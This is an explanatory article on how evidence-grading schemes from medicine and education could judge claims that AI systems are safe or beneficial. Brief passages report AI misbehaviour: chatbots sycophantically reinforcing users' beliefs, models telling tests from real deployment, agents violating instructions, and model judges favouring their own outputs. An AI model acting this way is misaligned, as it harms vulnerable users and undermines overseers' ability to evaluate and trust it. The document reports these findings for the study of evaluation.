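# Evidence standards for claims that an AI system is safe or beneficial

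## What safety and benefit claims about AI assert, and what is offered as evidence

An evidence standard is a rule for judging how far a set of studies supports a claim. Health care has had written standards for decades. The most widely used is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which reviewers gather the studies on a question, rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and give their reasons. Certainty here means how confident one can be that the true effect lies on a stated side of a threshold or within a stated range. Education has comparable schemes. Artificial intelligence has no agreed procedure of this kind, although schools, employers and regulators have to decide what to believe about it. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International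 Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Claims that an AI system is safe or beneficial are often short sentences, such as "this coding assistant speeds up programmers," "this AI tutor improves learning," or "this new model is safe to release." All three may be true, but nobody can check them as stated.

### Filling in the question

A claim that an AI assistant speeds up programmers can mean many different things. The programmers might be beginners, or they might be maintainers who have known their code for ten years and have less to gain. They might be compared with programmers using no AI or with programmers using last year's assistant. "Speed" could mean minutes spent on a set exercise, changes merged in a month, or hours that programmers believe they saved. A gain in the first week might shrink once colleagues start finding the bugs. The assistant is a particular model version inside a product,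 and the vendor can replace that version without changing the product's name.

The tutor claim has the same gaps, and it also doesn't specify which results count as learning. Pupils may do better on exercises while the tutor is helping them but no better in an examination three months later, and most parents would count only an improvement in the examination as learning.

"Safe to release" is the vaguest of the three because it does not specify an outcome. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by over 100 experts, defines a safe AI system in its glossary as one unlikely to cause harm, through malicious misuse or through malfunction. Someone still has to specify which harms count, who will use the system, which safeguards will be active, and how low the probability of harm must be. The claim also depends on what the model is compared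 with. The glossary defines marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A developer could therefore truthfully call a model's marginal risk small when the models already on the market are dangerous.

Health researchers close such gaps by stating four things before they look at any study: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome, or PICO. The tutor claim, written out as a PICO question, might read:

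- Population: among pupils aged 12 and 13 in ordinary mathematics classes at state schools,
- Intervention: does one 40-minute lesson a week with the tutor, on a named model version at its default settings, with a teacher in the room, for two terms,
- Comparison: as against the same 40 minutes on the teacher's usual written exercises,
- Outcome: raise marks on an independently written curriculum test, which pupils sit without AI four weeks after the last lesson?

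PICO has no separate element for time or model version, so both have to be specified within the other elements, and in AI the version is easy to forget. Once the question is fixed, a reader can see how closely a study matches it. A trial of an older model with university students answers a related but different question, a mismatch called indirectness. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents for drafting clinical guidelines. To check for this mismatch, the agents compare each study's population, intervention, comparison and outcomes with those of the target question.

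The release claim fits the template poorly because its outcome is an event that should not happen, and its population includes people trying to cause it.

### Capability, benefit, harm and the absence of harm

A capability claim is about what a system can do under stated conditions. Success in a well-run test is strong evidence that the system can do that task, as long as the answers were not in the training data. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failed task may reflect an ambiguous instruction or broken test software, and that prompt formats and settings are part of what a test measures.

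A capability claim can go beyond what the test supports, even when the benchmark is good. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which cannot (such as intelligence). Accurate arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly supports the claim that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. Developers have used GPQA scores to support broad claims about reasoning. The guide offers three questions for checking such claims: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

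To claim that a system is beneficial is to claim that people are better off with it than they would have been without it. Supporting that claim requires a comparison, which a capability test does not provide. Writers often conflate capability with benefit. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in a single sentence that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, that over 3 million researchers use them, and that the system has accelerated drug design. The first two figures are counts, but the claim about acceleration requires an estimate of how fast drug design would have gone without AlphaFold.

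One solid case is enough to show that a harm exists. Bengio and colleagues treat scams and non-consensual intimate images made with AI as well documented on this basis, while noting that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. A claim about how often a harm happens requires a count of all uses as well as the harmful ones. Cause can be harder still to establish. The UN panel writes that sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what users already believe, have been "linked to" severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Showing that the chatbots caused these incidents requires comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same people without them.

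The claim that a harm is absent is the broadest, because it covers every use and every user, including those no tester thought of, so one counterexample refutes it. Many tests that find no harm support the claim only to the extent that the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real deployment. The UN panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act with little supervision, will not violate instructions, and it finds growing evidence that they already violate them.

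Developers who argue that a model is safe because it cannot help someone build a weapon often cite its failure on a set of tests, but capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. In 2025, several developers could not make this argument because their testing had not ruled out that new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. The safety claim then concerned the model and its safeguards together, so evidence for it has to include attempts to get past the safeguards.

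### The evidence on offer

Benchmarks are the most common kind of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is inexpensive to run and makes models easy to compare. Researchers originally used benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, to find out which training methods worked better. Stanford HAI describes how the scores have since come to be treated as measures of real-world usefulness, often without evidence that they track it. In medicine, such a substitute measure is called a surrogate outcome. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" because results before release often seem to overstate practical utility. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who write about law and public administration, similarly argue that internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in use or about who gains and who loses.

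In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to provoke a model into doing something it should not. If they succeed, that is direct evidence of a weakness, but if they fail, the value of the result depends on their skill, the time they had and their access to the model.

Usage data show what people do with a system. Anthropic, for instance, clusters its users' queries and publishes statistics on the kinds of work they bring to its models. Such data are good evidence of adoption but poor evidence of benefit, since people also keep using things that do them no good. Surveys collect self-reported outcomes, such as whether users believe the tool helps them or how many hours a week they think it saves.

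Trials provide the comparison that a benefit claim needs, between people who have the AI system and people who do not. Safety researchers use the same design in uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and with, for example, only an internet search. Trials are slow by the standards of the field, and the model tested may be off the market by the time the results come out.

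System cards and third-party reviews can each combine several kinds of evidence. In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model and its judgement of the risks. The card can include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, but the company that wants to release the model chooses and describes them all. In a third-party review, an outside organisation runs its own tests or examines the developer's reasoning. These reviews are becoming more common. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that policymakers increasingly turn to the same evaluators, who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make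 them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

### Some statistical terms

Suppose researchers want to test whether an AI tutor raises marks, using a group of 200 pupils. In a randomised trial, a computer picks 100 of them at random to use the tutor, and the rest carry on as usual. Random selection tends to even out the two groups, including on things nobody thought to measure, such as help at home. In a non-randomised study, something other than chance determines who gets the tutor. For example, the researchers might compare pupils who signed up for it with pupils who did not, but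 the ones who signed up were keen and might have done better anyway.

Say the trial ends with an average of 60 marks in the tutor group and 55 in the other, and that the standard deviation, the typical spread of pupils' marks around the average, is 20. The effect size, written d, is the difference in standard deviations: (60 − 55) / 20 = 0.25. If marks follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. (Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples.)

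Five marks is an estimate from one draw of names, and another draw would have given a different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The standard error is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 marks, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.5 to 10.5 marks. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a tutor that does slight harm to one that works extremely well.

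A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a second, hypothetical trial with 800 pupils and the same spread of marks finds a gain of 2 marks, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so the larger trial gets four times the weight of the first. The pooled gain is (5 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 2.6 marks, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.1. Neither trial's own interval excludes zero, but the pooled interval just does, assuming both trials estimate the same effect.

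These intervals account only for chance. The interval would be just as narrow if the tutor's makers had written the test around the exercises in their own product.

### Who vouches for the evidence

In a July 2025 policy article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors divided the remaining work into evidence certification, which is deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible, and evidence synthesis, which is reviewing several pieces that may conflict. They judged the processes for both to be "nascent" in AI. They cited GRADE in health policy as an example of what a mature field has, and scientific peer review as a proxy that other fields can use. They also observed that mature fields differ in what they count as evidence. In health policy, evidence generally means trial results or observational data, while in economic policy it includes theoretical work such as macroeconomic forecasts.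 Because of these differences, the example of GRADE does not settle which norms AI should borrow.

The same article described the International AI Safety Report as well placed to do both jobs. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Because the field moves quickly, the report did not require sources to be peer reviewed, but it committed to citing only high-quality ones. It gave six indicators of quality: a source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature and interprets it accurately, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods and examines the choice of them, highlights its methodological limitations, and has been influential among scientists.

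Most of these six indicators are signs of a conscientious author. None of them covers how many people or test runs a study had, whether there was a comparison group, or who paid for the work, so a small study with no comparison group could meet all six. Influence is a doubtful indicator because a mistaken paper can be very influential. The indicators also apply to one source at a time, whereas a GRADE rating applies to all the studies on an outcome taken together.

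The introduction to the 2026 edition has no such list. It describes the material as a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. The safeguard on quality is human review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers keep full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. They consider the empirical evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others.

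Their reference list also has an asterisk beside every source that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors tied to one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have asterisks. Readers must decide for themselves how much to discount the marked sources.

The UN panel has a similar task but covers benefits as well as risks, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report describes evaluation methods as "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report leaves open how the panel's own independence is understood, secured and demonstrated.

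## How medicine and education grade a body of evidence

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration between health researchers who were dissatisfied with existing grading systems (GRADE Working Group, *What is GRADE?*). According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), those systems mixed the quality of the evidence with the strength of the advice, and readers could not see which judgements, or whose values, lay behind a grade. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse GRADE.

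Guidance on the method then accumulated over 20 years of journal articles, and some of it is out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for a shorter version, Core GRADE. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, and his co-authors set it out in seven further articles in the *BMJ*. It is their own proposal, which the working group has not formally endorsed. The group's official account is the GRADE Book. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of health research, expects the GRADE Book to replace the Handbook completely by the end of 2026. Core GRADE and the GRADE Book use the same four levels and the same five reasons for lowering a rating. The steps below follow Core GRADE.

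### Question, outcomes and threshold

Reviewers begin with a PICO question. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, advise them to frame it broadly, because a result that holds across varied groups applies to more people. A review of AI tutors might therefore include all pupils aged 8 to 16. If the reviewers suspect that older pupils gain more, they write down that hypothesis, including the direction of the difference, before they see any results, and test it later. They should have at most three such hypotheses, because testing more makes them more likely to find a difference that is due only to chance.

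Reviewers next list the outcomes that matter to the people affected, including harms, whether or not the studies measured them. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) allows up to seven in a review's main table. It warns that trials may report the intended benefit and common minor side effects but leave out rare harms. For an AI tutor, the list might include marks in an unaided test, marks a term later, and the share of pupils who stop attempting problems on their own. The reviewers would keep a row for that last outcome even if no trial had measured it.

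Reviewers also have to decide what they want to be certain of. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. One is zero, which suits asking whether a treatment has any effect. The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as important. Reviewers state this difference in absolute terms, because halving a risk can mean going from 40% to 20% or only from 2% to 1%.

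The threshold reviewers choose for a benefit can change the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision if they ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths, or if they consider preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 important. Reviewers who set the threshold at 10 must lower the rating, because the interval includes smaller benefits.

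The same method applies to the two hypothetical tutor trials, which had a pooled gain of 2.6 marks and an interval from 0.1 to 5.1. If reviewers are rating their certainty that the tutor raises marks at all, the rating stands, because the lower end of the interval is just above zero. If teachers say that a gain of less than 2 marks would not justify a weekly lesson, the reviewers rate their certainty that the gain is at least 2 marks. The interval crosses 2, so the rating drops a level. If the teachers want 4 marks, the estimate falls short, and the reviewers instead rate their certainty that the tutor makes little or no difference. That rating also drops, because the interval crosses 4. A vendor who says only that a tutor "improves marks" is using the lowest of these thresholds, a gain above zero.

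### Starting levels and rating down

Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low, because researchers can adjust only for the differences between groups that they have measured.

Evidence from studies with no comparison group is almost always rated very low certainty. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Because these events almost never happen spontaneously in a given month, the figures are as good as those from a rigorous trial. Few AI harms would qualify, because people also fall for scams and write faulty code without AI.

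Reviewers can rate down from the starting level for five reasons. One is risk of bias, which covers faults in how researchers designed or ran a study, such as letting the people who assess the outcome know who had the treatment. Reviewers use a checklist to class each study as low or high risk. When a meta-analysis includes both kinds, Core GRADE's rule depends on how much weight each carries. If the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight (Guyatt and colleagues suggest both cut-offs and leave the choice open), reviewers pool all the studies and rate down. In a review of 15 trials of ways to get young children to eat more vegetables, the high-risk trials had 69% of the weight, so the reviewers used the pooled result and lowered its rating.

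When low-risk studies carry at least 35 to 45% of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In the pneumonia trials, the average reduction in hospital stay with corticosteroids was 1.00 day in three low-risk trials with 1,288 patients and 4.41 days in six high-risk trials with 359 patients. Because the results differed so much and the low-risk trials carried 69% of the weight, the reviewers used only those three trials, reported a reduction of 1.00 day and did not lower their certainty rating. If the weights had been reversed, the same rule would have led them to report a pooled reduction of roughly 3.4 days with lower certainty.

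If the low-risk and high-risk studies agree, reviewers keep every study and the full rating because they infer that the faults had little effect on the results. That inference can be weak. In a review of colostrum for preterm infants, treated infants reached full feeding 4.19 days sooner in the low-risk trials and 3.47 days sooner in the high-risk ones. But both confidence intervals ran from about nine days sooner to a day or two later, so reviewers could have missed a substantial difference between the two sets.

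Reviewers also consider which way a flaw in a study would bias its result. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking the extra drug and would have been inclined to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers had no reason to rate down the evidence for this flaw. The same argument could strengthen a disappointing result about AI. If programmers who like their coding assistant report that it saved them no time, their liking for it does not explain the report, because it would have inclined them to report a benefit.

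Inconsistency means unexplained differences between results. Guyatt and colleagues have reviewers look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold the reviewers have chosen. Reviewers can also use I², the percentage of the variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than chance, but a high I² can mislead. In 13 trials of an anaesthetic injection for pain after knee replacement, I² was about 95%, yet 12 of the trials favoured the injection, so reviewers asking whether it relieves pain at all would not rate the evidence down. Reviewers asking whether it relieves pain by an important amount, which they put at 10 points on a 100-point scale, would rate the evidence down, because five trials fell below that mark and eight were at or above it.

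Reviewers also rate down for indirectness when the mismatch between the studies and the question is substantial, as Guyatt (2025) sets out in the fifth article of the series.

Reviewers lower the certainty rating by one level for imprecision when the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two when it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. One review compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so the evidence is of low certainty even if it has no other faults.

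Guyatt and colleagues are also wary of very large effects from small bodies of evidence, because attempts to replicate them often fail. If trials report that a treatment cuts a risk by more than 30 or 40%, reviewers calculate how many patients a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. If all the trials together have fewer patients than that, they lower the rating, even though the confidence interval does not cross the threshold. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as marks, the rule of thumb is 400 people per group.

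Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge, because reviewers have to guess about studies they cannot see. Sometimes a regulator's files reveal the missing studies. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, and 11 were published with a positive conclusion. Without such files, reviewers can check whether the small studies in a meta-analysis lean towards good results, although the statistical tests for this need at least ten studies and are unreliable even then. Guyatt and colleagues also advise suspicion when all the studies are small and industry sponsors ran most of them. No equivalent of the drug regulator's files exists for most claims that an AI product is beneficial, so a reviewer would usually have to rely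 on these weaker signs.

A rating should match the reviewers' considered overall judgement, not just the sum of the deductions. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, a reviewer describes a single trial with only a handful of events in the control group and one in the treatment group. The confidence interval excluded zero effect, and the reviewer could not see how to justify a rating as low as the evidence deserved. Guyatt replied that the certainty was clearly low, quite possibly very low, and gave the small sample as a reason to take off two levels. This flexibility protects readers from absurd ratings, but it also lets reviewers choose a rating first and then find deductions to justify it. Readers can at least see the stated reasons and dispute them.

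### Rating up

Reviewers can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence from low if it has no other serious faults. They consider raising it one level when the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2. These cut-offs come from modelling studies, which found that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce a relative risk above 2 and very unlikely to produce one above 5.

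The standard example is infant sleeping position. No trial in the review randomly assigned babies to sleep on their fronts. Observational studies found an odds ratio for sudden infant death of 4.46 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. Because sudden infant death is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The estimate is between 2 and 5, so the evidence rises one level, from low to moderate.

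A dose-response gradient can also justify a higher rating. In a meta-analysis of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each extra unit of radiation was associated with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But a gradient can come from something else that rises with the dose. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee developed pancreatic cancer more often. The cause turned out to be smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee. Usage data on AI can be misread in the same way. If the pupils who spend the most hours with an AI tutor improve the most, the reason may be that they also study the most.

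The cut-offs for large effects are of limited use for claims about AI benefits. They apply to risk ratios, while studies of tutors and coding assistants often report test scores or completion times. There is also no equivalent cut-off for a typical gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, which a modest difference in motivation between the groups could produce on its own.

### One rating per outcome, separate from the advice

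The same trials can provide strong evidence about one outcome and weak evidence about another, so reviewers rate each outcome separately. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut the risk of blood clots without symptoms from about 10 per 1,000 passengers to 1 per 1,000, with high certainty. For clots in surface veins, the certainty was moderate because the confidence interval included no difference. Passengers' legs also swelled much less, by 4.7 points on a 10-point scale, but the certainty was low because nobody had validated the scale or blinded the people doing the measuring. A single average rating would have hidden how weak the evidence on swelling was.

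Separate ratings also show when researchers have studied benefits more carefully than harms. In the other example, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, only 11 of 16 trials reported on side effects. A table for a coding assistant might show moderate certainty about time saved and very low certainty about security flaws.

Core GRADE attaches standard wording to each level of certainty. A treatment "improves" an outcome at high certainty, "likely improves" it at moderate and "may improve" it at low. At very low certainty, the reviewers write that they are very uncertain. A headline that an AI tutor "improves learning" therefore uses the wording for high certainty.

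Deciding what to recommend is a separate step from grading the evidence. Under GRADE, a recommendation can be for or against an option, and either strong or conditional. One kind of inoperable lung cancer shows why the Handbook keeps the strength of a recommendation separate from certainty in the evidence. High-quality trials found that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthened life by a few months on average, but with more harm and discomfort. Patients will reasonably differ over whether that is worth it, so a guideline panel may make only a conditional recommendation despite excellent evidence. Similarly, a head teacher could be certain that a tutor raises marks by 2.6 and still decline to buy it because of cost or privacy.

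*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, with exceptions in special circumstances.

### Education's schemes

The main US scheme for grading education research, the What Works Clearinghouse, starts by rating single studies. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, set it up in 2002 to review studies of teaching programmes. A study can meet the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations, meet them with reservations, or not meet them. The rating reflects how trustworthy the study's comparison is, so a study that finds no benefit can still get the top rating.

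A randomised trial earns the top rating if it loses few pupils, because those who drop out are rarely typical. If pupils who struggled with an AI tutor skip the final test, the tutor group's average rises even if no one learned more. The Clearinghouse considers both the share of all pupils missing from the results and the difference in that share between the groups. It sets limits intended to keep the resulting bias to 0.05 standard deviations or less. When a trial loses 20% of its pupils overall, the stricter of two limits allows a gap of about 5 percentage points between the groups, and the looser one allows about 10.

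Trials that lose too many pupils and non-randomised studies must pass a further check, called baseline equivalence. Reviewers look at how similar the groups of pupils in the final analysis were at the start, usually on an earlier test. A difference of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable. Between 0.05 and 0.25, the researchers must adjust for it statistically, and above 0.25 the study fails. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 marks, those limits are 1 mark and 5 marks. Studies that pass in this way meet the standards only with reservations, because groups with matching marks can still differ in motivation.

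The Every Student Succeeds Act, the federal schools law of 2015, has four tiers of evidence for rating a programme. The first three require at least one well-designed and well-implemented study showing a statistically significant benefit, which in practice means a confidence interval that excludes zero. Strong evidence requires an experiment, and moderate evidence requires a quasi-experiment, in which researchers compare similar groups without random assignment. Promising evidence can come from a correlational study that controls statistically for selection bias. The fourth tier requires no study of the programme itself, but a school must have a rationale, based on good research or a positive evaluation, for thinking the programme is likely to work, and must make continuing efforts to study its effects.

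A product that does nothing can meet a requirement for "at least one" positive study by chance if it is tested enough times. If a company ran ten trials of such a product, the chance that at least one would show a significant benefit would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. In its guidance on the Act, the Department of Education reduces this risk for the top two tiers by asking for large samples from more than one site and by considering unfavourable findings from other good studies. But trials that find no significant effect in either direction do not necessarily stop a positive one from counting, whereas in a GRADE review they would pull the pooled estimate towards zero.

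England's Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, gives ratings of up to five padlocks. One use of these ratings is to grade a single trial on its design, the smallest effect it could reliably detect and the share of pupils lost. To earn five padlocks, a trial must use random assignment, be able to detect an effect below 0.2 standard deviations and lose no more than about 10% of its pupils. Other threats to the result can then reduce the score.

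The Foundation's Teaching and Learning Toolkit covers whole approaches, such as homework or small-group tuition, and its padlocks rate the body of research on each one. The number of studies determines how many padlocks an approach starts with. It then loses padlocks if too few of the studies are recent, randomised or independently evaluated, or if their results vary a great deal without explanation. This is the education scheme closest to GRADE, but the two differ in a way that would matter for AI products. In the Toolkit, a lack of independent evaluation counts directly against the evidence, while Core GRADE treats commercial funding mainly as a sign that unfavourable studies may be missing.

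### The Clearinghouse after the 2025 cuts

In February 2025 the US government's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences. The team put the savings at $881 million. The think tank FutureEd thought the real figure was probably much lower, because many projects were nearly complete and the government had already paid for most of the work. The Institute has a small staff and relies on outside contractors.

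The Clearinghouse lost some of those contracts. One, worth $23.3 million, was to help outside evaluators study projects that the Department of Education funds. It lasted from 15 January to 10 February 2025, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* (2025). The news outlet KVIA reported that the cuts might also indefinitely postpone new practice guides, which turn research into advice for teachers. The Clearinghouse had published 30 of these guides since 2007 and was preparing others on chronic absence and pupil behaviour.

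The Clearinghouse has continued to review single studies, completing 271 new reviews between October and 5 February 2026, according to Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026). Its work combining studies into advice is less certain to continue. Opinions differ on how much teachers will miss. In Education Next's *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, a veteran trainer of teachers and school leaders said they had never met an educator who used the Clearinghouse.

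### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it rates | Levels | What the lowest passing level admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | High, moderate, low, very low | There is no pass mark; very low admits even studies with no comparison group |
| What Works Clearinghouse | The comparison in a single study | Meets standards without reservations, meets them with reservations, does not meet them | A non-randomised comparison, or a trial with heavy losses, whose groups started out similar enough |
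| Every Student Succeeds Act | The support for a programme | Strong, moderate, promising, demonstrates a rationale | A rationale and a plan to study the effects, with no study of the programme itself |
| Education Endowment Foundation, trials | A single trial | Zero to five padlocks | There is no formal pass mark; one padlock admits a weak comparison or very heavy losses |
| Education Endowment Foundation, Toolkit | The research on a whole approach | Zero to five padlocks | One padlock admits a small or seriously flawed set of studies; at zero the Toolkit gives no estimate |

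The schemes can give the same evidence different ratings. Suppose the two hypothetical tutor trials lost almost no pupils and had no other faults. Both would meet the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations. GRADE reviewers would have high certainty that the tutor raises marks, or moderate certainty that it raises them by at least 2. But neither trial alone found a significant benefit, so an official who considered them separately would place the tutor no higher than the Act's fourth tier. In the Toolkit, two trials would be too few for AI tutoring to receive even one padlock.

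## Bias within a single study, including self-reported outcomes

Before reviewers rate a body of evidence, they have to judge each study in it. For randomised trials in health care, the standard tool is RoB 2, which Cochrane's methodologists published in 2019. Reviewers answer factual questions about a trial, such as whether the staff who enrolled participants could foresee the next assignment. The answers lead to a rating of "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk of bias" in each of five domains, and the overall rating is usually the worst of the five.

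Each rating applies to one result, not the whole trial. In a trial of an AI tutor, the result for exam marks could have a low risk of bias while the result for how much pupils think they learned has a high risk.

Many trials receive a middle rating for risk of bias because their papers omit information. *Hyaluronic Acid as an Adjunct in Bone Regeneration*, a review of a substance used to help bone regrow, rated most of its randomised trials "some concerns", usually because the researchers running them had not properly explained how they concealed the assignments or had not registered a protocol. Only three trials were at low risk in all five domains.

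### The five domains in a study of AI

Bias can enter through the randomisation process if whoever enrols participants knows which group comes next. For example, a head teacher who can see the random list assigning classes to an AI tutor or to ordinary lessons might hold back a difficult class until the next place is in the ordinary group. Reviewers also check whether the groups differed at the start by more than chance would explain.

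The domain called deviations from intended interventions covers what people do once they know their group. A drug trial can hide group assignment with a placebo, but a programmer can see whether there is a coding assistant on the screen. In a trial of an AI tutor, a teacher who knows her class is in the control group might give it extra help, and the pupils might use a chatbot at home. If the tutor raises marks by 5 points, and 30% of the control group uses something just as good, the trial will show a gain of about 3.5 points.

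Whether chatbot use at home biases the result depends on the question. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor wants to know what it adds to what pupils already do, which for some includes using chatbots. A researcher comparing the tutor with no AI at all will underestimate its effect. Dropping the pupils who didn't follow the study plan is a poor remedy, because those who used the tutor exactly as planned were probably keener to begin with.

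The What Works Clearinghouse limits how many pupils a trial may lose because missing outcome data can bias the result. Suppose the weakest tenth of the tutor group misses the hypothetical tutor test. If marks follow a bell curve, the group's average rises by 3.9 marks, more than the pooled gain of 2.6 marks in the two hypothetical trials.

To assess bias in outcome measurement, reviewers check who scored the outcome and whether the scorers knew which group each participant was in. A teacher who likes the AI tutor may mark essays more generously when she knows the students used it. Automatic marking doesn't always remove this kind of bias. Arjun Panickssery and co-authors (2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries above other summaries that people judged equally good, so a model that marks AI-assisted essays may favour them. When participants report an outcome themselves,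 they are the scorers, and in most AI trials they know which group they were in.

The last domain is selection of the reported result. A trial of a coding assistant might record minutes per task, lines of code, bugs and the programmers' satisfaction, after one week and after six. A researcher who sees all of these before choosing which to report as the main result will probably find one that looks good. If the researcher publishes a dated analysis plan before the data come in, reviewers can check whether the main result is the one the plan named.

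### Raters who disagree, and newer tools

Trained reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2. Silvia Minozzi and co-authors (2020) had four raters apply it independently to results from 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed more in a later study by the same group, after they had settled on written instructions for the specific topic. A "low risk" label on an AI trial is therefore much less useful without the reasons for it.

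*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler tool for randomised trials. Its six core items are how researchers generated the random sequence, how they concealed it, whether participants, care providers and outcome assessors were blinded, and which outcome data are missing from the analysis. Reviewers record what happened on each item and then judge whether it matters. *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* (Sterne, 2025) applies this to blinding. If participants knew their group, reviewers judge how likely that knowledge was to have influenced the outcome, given what the participants expected. This suits AI trials, nearly all of which would otherwise fail the blinding item.

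ROBUST-RCT has no fixed rule for combining the item ratings into an overall one, so each team writes its own. *Effects of resistance training on frailty-related outcomes*, a review of exercise for frail older people, counts a trial as high risk if any item is high risk. *Comparative efficacy of non-pharmacological interventions for individuals with cannabis use disorder*, the protocol for another review, has separate rules for subjective and objective outcomes. For objective outcomes, a lack of blinding can't by itself make a trial high risk. If a reviewer thinks that knowing about the AI probably affected how hard programmers worked in a trial timed by computer, the trial would be high risk under the exercise review's rule but could still be low risk under the cannabis protocol's.

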